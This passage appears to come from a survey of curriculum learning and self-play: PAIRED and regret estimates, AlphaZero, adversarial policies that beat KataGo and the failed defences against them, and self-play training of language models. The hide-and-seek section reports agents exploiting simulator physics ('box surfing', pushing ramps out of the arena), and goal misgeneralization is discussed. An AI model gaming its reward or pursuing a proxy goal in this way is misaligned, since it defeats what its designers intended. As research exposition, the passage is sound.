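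In practice, a poor estimate can lead the designer to build the wrong environments. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the ally. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed this failure over the course of training. The ally drove well, but the solver fell behind and never recovered. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million training steps, yet after 5 million the solver still could not drive round simple circular tracks. The ally could, although it had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

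The gap between the two agents kept the designer's reward high but did not help the solver catch up. Mediratta and colleagues therefore trained the solver to imitate the ally, an idea they took from OpenAI's robot arm work, where Bob imitated Alice. They also added a bonus for variety, because the designer tended to settle on a narrow set of levels. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods of the time.

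Many of those methods no longer trained a designer. Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random, estimates the solver's regret on each and replays those with high estimates. Jiang and colleagues proved that this too leads to a minimax regret policy at equilibrium, if the solver learns only from the replayed levels and not from its first attempts at random ones.

Without an ally, these methods have to estimate regret from the solver alone. One estimate compares the solver's highest score so far on a level with the score it currently predicts. Another averages the amounts by which results exceeded the solver's predictions.

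Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, with the solver's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels that the solver completed only sometimes. The first rose slightly with the success rate, and the second was so noisy that it also favoured levels the solver had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went into levels from which the solver could learn nothing more.

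They replaced regret with a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. The score is zero for levels that the solver always or never completes, and highest at a solve rate of 50 per cent. Goal GAN's intermediate difficulty is an earlier version of the same idea. By default, the method tries the solver on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of the training levels from these. In both navigation and grid worlds, it did better than the regret-based methods when they were compared on the levels where each performed worst. But it needs extra attempts to measure p, and its basic form works only for tasks that end in success or failure.

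Rutherford and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the idea of regret from its estimates. They scored levels by 1 − p, which is close to the true regret if every level is solvable. This worked as well as p(1 − p) when they removed the unsolvable levels beforehand, but did badly when they left them in, because those levels got the highest scores. True regret would be zero for those levels, but calculating it requires knowing which levels can be solved.

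Researchers have since worked on both approaches. *TRACED* (2025) extends the usual regret estimate with a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change next. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a direct method that trains an optimal policy for every level it evaluates, which requires a great deal of computation. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1 − p) instead.

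### Regret that no amount of practice can remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can lead to bad training if the solver lacks information. Suppose a corridor ends in a T-junction, with the goal on the left in half the mazes and on the right in the others, and the solver cannot see which. It earns 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The solver can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew the correct side would earn 1, so the solver's regret stays at 1 however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that a designer that maximises regret will keep choosing these junctions over ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9 but the solver could still improve.

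Their clearest experiment had 64 levers, only one of them correct. The designer decided whether the solver could see which. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 when the answer was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer has an average regret of about 19.7, which the solver cannot reduce. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. Training on the highest-regret levels therefore consisted almost entirely of guessing, and the solver failed even when it could see the correct lever. Its policy was still a minimax-regret policy, because its worst-case regret was as low as possible.

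Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the solver on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets aside those levels, along with any that the solver cannot tell apart from them, and repeats the process on the rest without changing the solver's behavior on the levels set aside. With ReMiDi, the solver learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to show the problem and acknowledged that it had not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they gave is that existing methods estimate regret imperfectly, so they select high-regret levels less consistently.

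Regret has an advantage over the solve rate when an agent has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that can learn to pursue a proxy, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is, instead of finding the cheese. Designers that selected for high regret usually chose more of the levels where the two goals conflict. In the cheese task, agents trained this way learned the true goal even when only 1 per cent of the available levels showed the difference, whereas agents trained on random levels learned the proxy. An agent that always follows the proxy may have a solve rate p of zero on the levels where the goals conflict, and the score p(1 − p) would then be zero, as it is for an impossible level, while the true regret would be high.

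## AlphaZero, and the flaws found in agents trained by competition

Goal GAN, AMIGo and PAIRED each need a carefully designed reward to keep the proposer's tasks useful. In a two-player game such as chess, a copy of the learner can provide the challenge instead, so there is no proposer to train. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, the best-known system of this kind. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random play. Its direct predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had played only Go.

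Like Samuel's checkers program, the strongest chess programs of the time still scored positions by adding up weighted features, which human experts had refined over several decades. AlphaZero replaced these features with a neural network. It used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, though DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

### How AlphaZero learns

Given a board position s, the network computes two outputs:

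(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

Playing the most probable move in p would amount to moving at a glance. AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which in training ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation works as follows:

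1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves through positions it has already examined. At each one it favours moves that have a high probability in p, have led to high values in earlier simulations, and have had few visits so far.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the network evaluates that position.
3. The program includes the new value v in the running average for each move along the line.

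The visit counts then give a second list of move probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.05, but the positions after it turned out well and 400 of the 800 simulations went through it. Its probability in π is then 0.5. Because π takes later positions into account, it is usually a better guide than p.

AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides in this way, drawing each one at random according to π. It also adds some noise to p at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. When the game is over, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

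l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

over positions from many games. The first term is the error in predicting the result. If v was 0.3 for a player who went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so in the example above it pushes the move's probability up from 0.05 towards 0.5. The third term discourages large parameters, and c controls how strongly.

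The network thus learns to predict the result of the search. A better network improves the next searches, which then provide better training targets. Training on search results also eases credit assignment, because the search provides a separate target for every move.

AlphaGo Zero used a safeguard similar to Samuel's, in which a new network took over the self-play games only after winning more than 55 per cent of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network for self-play.

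### Matches against the strongest programs

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate 44 million games. After four hours, its rating passed that of Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

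Some chess experts objected to the conditions of the match. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reported that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had to play without its usual book of opening moves. He still thought AlphaZero would have won, but by a smaller margin. Others pointed to the difference in hardware.

DeepMind's next paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), addressed most of this. It reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, with three hours per side and extra time for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also clearly beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

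AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The 2017 paper suggests that AlphaZero's search worked well with a neural network partly because Monte Carlo tree search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish's alpha-beta search looks for the best move and the best reply at every step, and can carry the largest error back to the current position.

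The two approaches have since merged to some extent. Stockfish's neural networks now learn from over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, according to the project's notes for version 18. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong.

### Why board games suited this method

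AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but it had what Silver and colleagues called "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It could work out exactly which position would follow each move, so its search could look many moves ahead without any error about their effects. A simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, unlike a simulated robot arm, which only approximates a physical arm.

The rules also determine who has won, so there is no reward model that could score a game incorrectly, and neither player can change the scoring. The designers only had to decide how to score games that ran too long, which they counted as draws in chess and shogi.

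Finally, AlphaZero always had an opponent at the right level because, as in any symmetric self-play, it played against itself. It did not need to estimate regret, as PAIRED did to keep its mazes challenging but possible.

Few other tasks meet all these conditions. Researchers have come closest with language models by training them on word games and board games. Debate was modelled on game self-play, but it replaces the rules with a judge who can be wrong.

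An agent that plays a copy of itself may also never correct a weakness that both players fail to notice, because neither will exploit it. Tesauro had warned of an extreme case of this in games without dice.

### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

Average strength and worst-case strength are different measures. Let W(a, b) be the probability that player a beats player b. If a plays a copy of itself and they take turns moving first, each wins half of the decisive games, however good or bad a is. A rating summarises W(a, b) over the opponents that a has met, while robustness depends on the lowest value of W(a, b) over all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock draws every game against a copy and loses every game to a player who always chooses paper.

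There were reasons to expect the gap to be small in Go. Some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. Some researchers had also argued that loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer among highly skilled players of real games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict the replies. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run this network on any position but could not see its parameters.

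An adversary with random parameters would almost always lose to KataGo, so the team used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger versions, and then opponents that used more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing whenever this could affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

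Training against the patched program produced a much more serious exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The exploit also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
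|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but is not a practical defence, because ten million simulations take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, which cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low, but here the network made the same kind of mistake in one position after another.

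The adversary was trained with 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it still lost to human amateurs. Skilled play was supposed to rule out this kind of loop, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack unaided. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

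KataGo remains extremely hard to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 it lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours on the clock, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Most observers had expected him to lose even with the head start and extra time. By contrast, an expert who knew the exploit could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

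Other programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but very high for a player that loses to amateurs. People have also beaten both programs with the ring attack. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work in which another team attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 65 per cent of games when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

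### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Within months, the original adversary had almost stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against one new version that used 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against a version that used 4,096 simulations per move, still relying on a ring in a slightly different form.

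In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In each case, they trained new adversaries against the defended program instead of only replaying the old attack.

The second defence was an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first trained to resist the latest adversary, playing 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or ran out of computing time. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but could not reliably beat the last one.

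The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 simulations per move.

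The new adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
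| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not involve a ring. The attacker sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marked the forbidden moves.

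The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power and won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Stopping any particular attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, which would require a faster way to find them.

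The harder problem was that the defences did not generalise. Human players find the various rings similar and about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. But after training on many examples of one kind of ring, the programs still lost to a different kind.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that meets only opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little and learn to judge the safety of stones in a way that fails on rings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play. In August 2026, the KataGo training site announced a change to transformers for its self-play games because the new networks are stronger. The earlier result gives little reason to expect that this change alone will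 remove the weakness.

If the cause is a lack of variety, one remedy is to train against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods on a two-player task by freezing each trained agent and training an exploiter to beat it. Agents trained against populations were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but each agent's exploiter eventually won more than half its games.

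Ordinary matches can miss such differences altogether. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, compared agents that were closely matched when they played each other. When each agent instead faced an opponent trained to beat it, they were 28 percentage points apart. The study trained only one opponent per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result shows why a rating from ordinary games is weak evidence of robustness.

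### Tool use in hide-and-seek

The rules of Go are short and centuries old. For most other tasks, the designers of a self-play system also have to build the environment the agents compete in, and they may not know everything the agents can do in it.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

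After that, the hiders each received a reward of 1 at every step when all of them were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nothing rewarded the agents for touching a box or a ramp, but they learned to use both:

1. At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
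3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the competition worked as a curriculum without anyone choosing the tasks. The agents needed a great deal of practice, and fewer of these stages appeared when the arenas varied less.

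The researchers compared this with a count-based exploration bonus. When the bonus depended only on the positions of the boxes, a lone agent moved them around a lot. When it also included details such as rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. The designers had to decide which features of the world were interesting, which they did not have to do for hide-and-seek.

The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek transferred only partly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulator, with some further training on each. On three tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites, they did better than both agents starting from scratch and agents previously trained with the exploration bonus. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built shelters in millions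 of games. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be easily reused.

### Box surfing and other exploits

The research team expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked, since the seekers seemed to have no way left to get over the walls. After 380 million games, however, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' shelter.

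This "box surfing" worked because the designers had let agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. In the real world, a person standing on a crate cannot move it along by pulling on it. "We were definitely surprised by things like that," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

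After 458 million games, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. But their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock everything. The competition had produced a defence against the exploit but had not removed the flaw that made it possible. Because the reward depended only on who could see whom, surfing became as much a part of the game as building a shelter.

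Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several other exploits from OpenAI's account of the project. Hiders used a quirk in how the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when nothing penalised leaving the play area, a hider took a box and kept running.

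It is debatable whether some of these behaviours are failures. Taking a box and running away is a reasonable way to avoid being seen, and surfing showed that the agents could find strategies their designers had missed. They are failures only relative to the experiment's purpose, which was to produce skills that would make sense in a physical world. The reward did not capture that purpose, so there was no reason to expect better play to serve it. A stronger opponent helps only if the exploit leaves an opening that the opponent can use.

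In the final version, the designers discouraged hiders from running away by giving any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square a reward of −10. This was ten times the usual penalty for being seen.

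## Word games and board games for language models

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determine who has won, but ordinary text has no such rules. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which uses human answers as the standard instead. An old copy of a model answers a set of prompts, and a new copy learns to tell these answers from the human ones and to favour the human ones. The new copy then takes the old copy's place in the next round. The model's average on a public leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while ordinary training on the same kind of data had stopped helping. But SPIN still needs human answers, and these limit how far the model can improve. Chen and colleagues proved that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow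 the same distribution as the human ones, which leaves no difference for the model to learn from.

### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues looked for a language game with a winner that a program could identify. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), they chose Adversarial Taboo and called their training method SPAG. One player, the attacker, knows a secret target word and tries to get the other, the defender, to say it unawares. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word without using it by accident, and can end the game at any time by announcing a guess. A game ends in one of four ways:

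- The defender says the word without realising it, and the attacker wins.
- The defender guesses correctly and wins.
- The defender guesses wrongly, and the attacker wins.
- The turns run out, and the game is a draw.

Suppose the word is "bridge" and the attacker asks how people in Prague get to the other side of the river. The defender loses by replying "usually by a bridge". A more careful defender says "on foot or by tram" and notes that the question was about crossing water. Every hint that makes the defender more likely to say the word also makes the word easier to guess. If the attacker then asks what Roman engineers built with stone arches, the defender can win by announcing "bridge", but would lose by guessing "aqueduct".

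The team trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither could reliably follow the rules at first, so the team had GPT-4 play both sides of one game for each of 30,000 common words and trained the models to imitate the winners. In each of three rounds of self-play, each model then played against a copy of itself on words from a list of 50,000 and learned from the results. Learning from bad moves as well as good ones made training unstable, so the team used only the winner's side of each game. They also mixed in general instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities.

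They measured the effect with the geometric mean of eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning:

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The scores rose with every round of self-play, but the gains were small. Self-play added 1.4 points for LLaMA and about 1 for Baichuan, compared with the models trained only on instruction data after imitation.

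After self-play on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, LLaMA did worse than the untrained model. Cheng and colleagues took this as support for adversarial games, though they suspected that Guess My City covered too few topics. They did not study whether the models learned to cheat or bluff to win, and urged developers to check for this.

### Three games and one set of weights

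In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues left out the imitation stage and trained models entirely by self-play on three simple games:

- **TicTacToe**, on the usual 3 by 3 board.
- **Kuhn Poker**, with a deck of only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip and receives one card. A player can bet a second chip, and the other must match it or fold.
- **Simple Negotiation**, in which the players trade goods such as wheat and wood. Each player values the goods differently, so a trade can benefit both, but the scoring still treats one player's win as the other's loss.

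On each turn, the model reads the game state, writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. A program carries out the move and passes the new state to the other player. The reward comes only at the end of the game, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and applies to everything the player wrote during the game. AlphaZero's search gave it a separate target for every move, but SPIRAL has no search, so it has to learn which moves mattered from the final results of many games.

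The same network plays both sides, and its role is given in the prompt. An update that improves its play as the first player therefore also gives it a stronger opponent when it plays second.

### A separate baseline for each role

Many games favour one side. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player was winning 62 per cent of self-play games. A win from the weaker side is then better evidence of good play than a win from the stronger side. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward, b, for each role in each game, and replaced the reward R in the policy gradient with the advantage

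A = R − b

After each game, the new b is 95 per cent of the old b plus 5 per cent of R. If the first player wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. Subtracting these averages makes a win worth 0.8 to the first player and 1.2 to the second, and a loss worth −1.2 and −0.8. A single average for both roles would stay at zero, because the two players' rewards cancel in every game.

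Subtracting a baseline can make individual updates less noisy without changing the average direction of the policy gradient. When the researchers trained without these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning, which they called thinking collapse. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet". Its score on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent at around step 150 of 400.

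The comparison was with a plain policy gradient, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from separating the roles. Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested this more directly in *MARSHAL* (2025), which trained a model by self-play on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. When they pooled the two roles, the average score of a model trained on Kuhn Poker fell from 63 to 29 on a harder poker game. Pooling had little effect on a model trained on Hanabi, where both players have similar rewards.

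### Self-play compared with fixed opponents and expert games

Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in general knowledge and science. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training in following instructions:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn Poker against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn Poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
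| Kuhn Poker, imitation of expert games | 37.4 |
| Kuhn Poker, self-play | 43.4 |
| All three games, imitation of expert games | 39.7 |
| All three games, self-play | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |

The "up to 10%" gain in the paper's summary is thus about 10 percentage points. The gain persisted when the team repeated the main experiment with three random seeds.

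Models trained against a fixed opponent ended up slightly worse than the untrained model, and training against random moves led to collapse. The win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as learning to exploit one opponent's habits. Gemini's strength at first may have been part of the problem, since a model that loses every game learns little from its rewards. *MARSHAL* also found that fixed opponents caused overfitting. After training on Kuhn Poker against an expert program, its model scored zero on all five other games.

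The expert in the imitation tests was Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. It played against itself, and the team collected 25,000 winning trajectories, each recording one player's reasoning and moves. Copying them produced a little over half of the gain from self-play on the three games. Using 52,000 trajectories did not help, so a shortage of examples does not explain the difference.

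Self-play also raised the average by 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 8 points for Octothinker-8B-Base. Models already trained to follow instructions or to reason at length gained much less: 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.4 for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Does skill at games transfer to mathematics?

Liu and colleagues argued that the models learned ways of reasoning in games and reused them in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 Kuhn Poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. It found three patterns in both:

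| Pattern | Share of games | Share of mathematics attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the possible cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising regularities | 35% | 45% |

These figures, from late in training, show that the same habits appeared in both settings, but not that the games taught the model to use them in mathematics, where going through cases is a standard method. The classification can also include answers that only look like case analysis. In the paper's worked example, the model learns to label the three parts of a question about the age of the universe as "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3", which is tidier but doesn't analyze alternative possibilities.

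A simpler explanation is that the games taught the base model to finish its reasoning and give an answer in the required form. Before training, the model's games lasted an average of 1.69 moves. TicTacToe needs at least five moves to produce a winner, so many games probably ended with an invalid move. Training on TicTacToe alone also raised the model's win rate at a dice game, Pig, from 0.2 to 97.6 per cent. This gain more likely came from learning to make valid moves than from learning TicTacToe strategy, which seems to have little use in a dice game. The smaller gains of instruction-trained models also fit this explanation.

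Practising the format cannot fully explain the gains, because the models that played fixed opponents practised the same format without improving on the benchmarks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested the idea separately, with reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems. Rewarding only the format of the answer left the model's average on other benchmarks at 49.4, and random rewards did not help either. That model improved only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

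Another possibility is that these base models improve under almost any sensible training. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 ordinary mathematics problems produced a slightly higher average than SPIRAL, 46.0 against 44.5. Games may still add something, because self-play after the mathematics training raised the average to about 48. Games alone were no better for training than the problems they were meant to replace, but they do not require anyone to write problems or check answers.

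Later attempts to reproduce SPIRAL found smaller gains. In *Stratagem* (2026), Feng, Yin and colleagues ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose by 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of the 4.4-point gain came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, did not change, and the score on another, AMC-23, fell from 50 to 45 per cent. These competitions have only 30 and 40 problems, so a few lucky answers can change the scores a lot. Feng and colleagues also appear to have used much less computing power than the original experiment. When *MARSHAL* applied SPIRAL to the more capable Qwen3-4B, the average over seven benchmarks rose by 3 points, with no change on AIME and a small fall on graduate-level science questions.

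Feng and colleagues argued that winning and losing are poor guides to what will transfer. A model gets the same reward for winning at poker whether it reasons that "the king beats the queen" or lists the cases and calculates their expected values. They therefore had GPT-4 score how abstract each game's reasoning was and how well it developed over the game, and used the scores to strengthen or weaken the updates. The AIME score rose from 10 to 20 per cent, which is three more problems. Their method makes training depend on another model's judgement of good reasoning, which SPIRAL had avoided.

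The most informative comparison comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues in *GameSmith* (2026). They had Qwen3-32B either play games or solve ordinary reasoning problems, and trained smaller models to imitate it, using the same amount of text each time. They then measured the average over 13 benchmarks:

| Imitation data | Qwen3-4B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
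| Game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| A larger set of games | 62.5 | 65.1 | 47.9 |

Training on SPIRAL's games helped Qwen about as much as training on ordinary problems. The games did not help Mistral-Nemo, while ordinary problems added more than 10 points. Transfer from games therefore occurs in some models but not all. The poor results from training without reasoning show that copying the answer format is not enough, although this control also taught the models to answer without thinking, which would hurt them anyway.

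The larger set included 26 new games written by a language model. To keep the rewards reliable, Li and colleagues kept the reward code fixed and let the model write only the rules of play. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the team rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different results.

Qwen's average rose from 59.1 to 63.5 when the number of game families increased from 4 to 23 and the number of trajectories stayed fixed. The skills that improved most were those the games exercise directly, logical deduction and keeping track of a changing situation. The new games' main advantage over SPIRAL's was in mathematics, probably because many of them involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand. These results look more like practice carrying over to similar tasks than a general reasoning ability emerging from competition.

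Self-play itself added little after this imitation stage. With SPIRAL's games and method, it raised the four models' averages by 0.2 to 1.9 points. With the larger set of games, SPIRAL's baselines worked badly because the model played each variant only a few times. Li and colleagues replaced them with estimates that pool information from similar games, and gained 0.3 to 2.8 points. Self-play may help more when a model has not first learned from a stronger one, as in SPIRAL, but imitation might have produced some of the same gains.

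*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used the results of game search to guide the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, much as AlphaZero did with its own network. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. For Qwen3-8B, however, transfer depended on whether the model's thinking mode was on.

### SAGE and the contest over problems

*SAGE* (Self-play Adversarial Games for Enhancement) turns problem-setting into a game. One copy of a model, the setter, writes a problem and predicts its answer. Another copy, the solver, tries the problem independently. The setter earns a positive reward only if its answer is right and the solver fails, which is close to the rule in HORSE.

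In the Code-Game version, the problems are Python programs, and running the code determines the correct answer. In the Math-Game version, an outside language model grades the answers. *SAGE* reports gains of up to 10 per cent on the MATH benchmark, 8 per cent on programming problems and 6 per cent on science questions, for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Training on either code or mathematics also improved performance on the other. When the researchers removed the opponent but kept rewards that depended on running the code, the improvement shrank by 40 to 70 per cent. Competition therefore seems to have helped beyond what practice with checked answers provided.

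The setter's incentive is easy to work out. Let s be the probability that its answer is right, and p the solver's solve rate. If the two attempts are independent, the setter wins with probability

s(1 − p)

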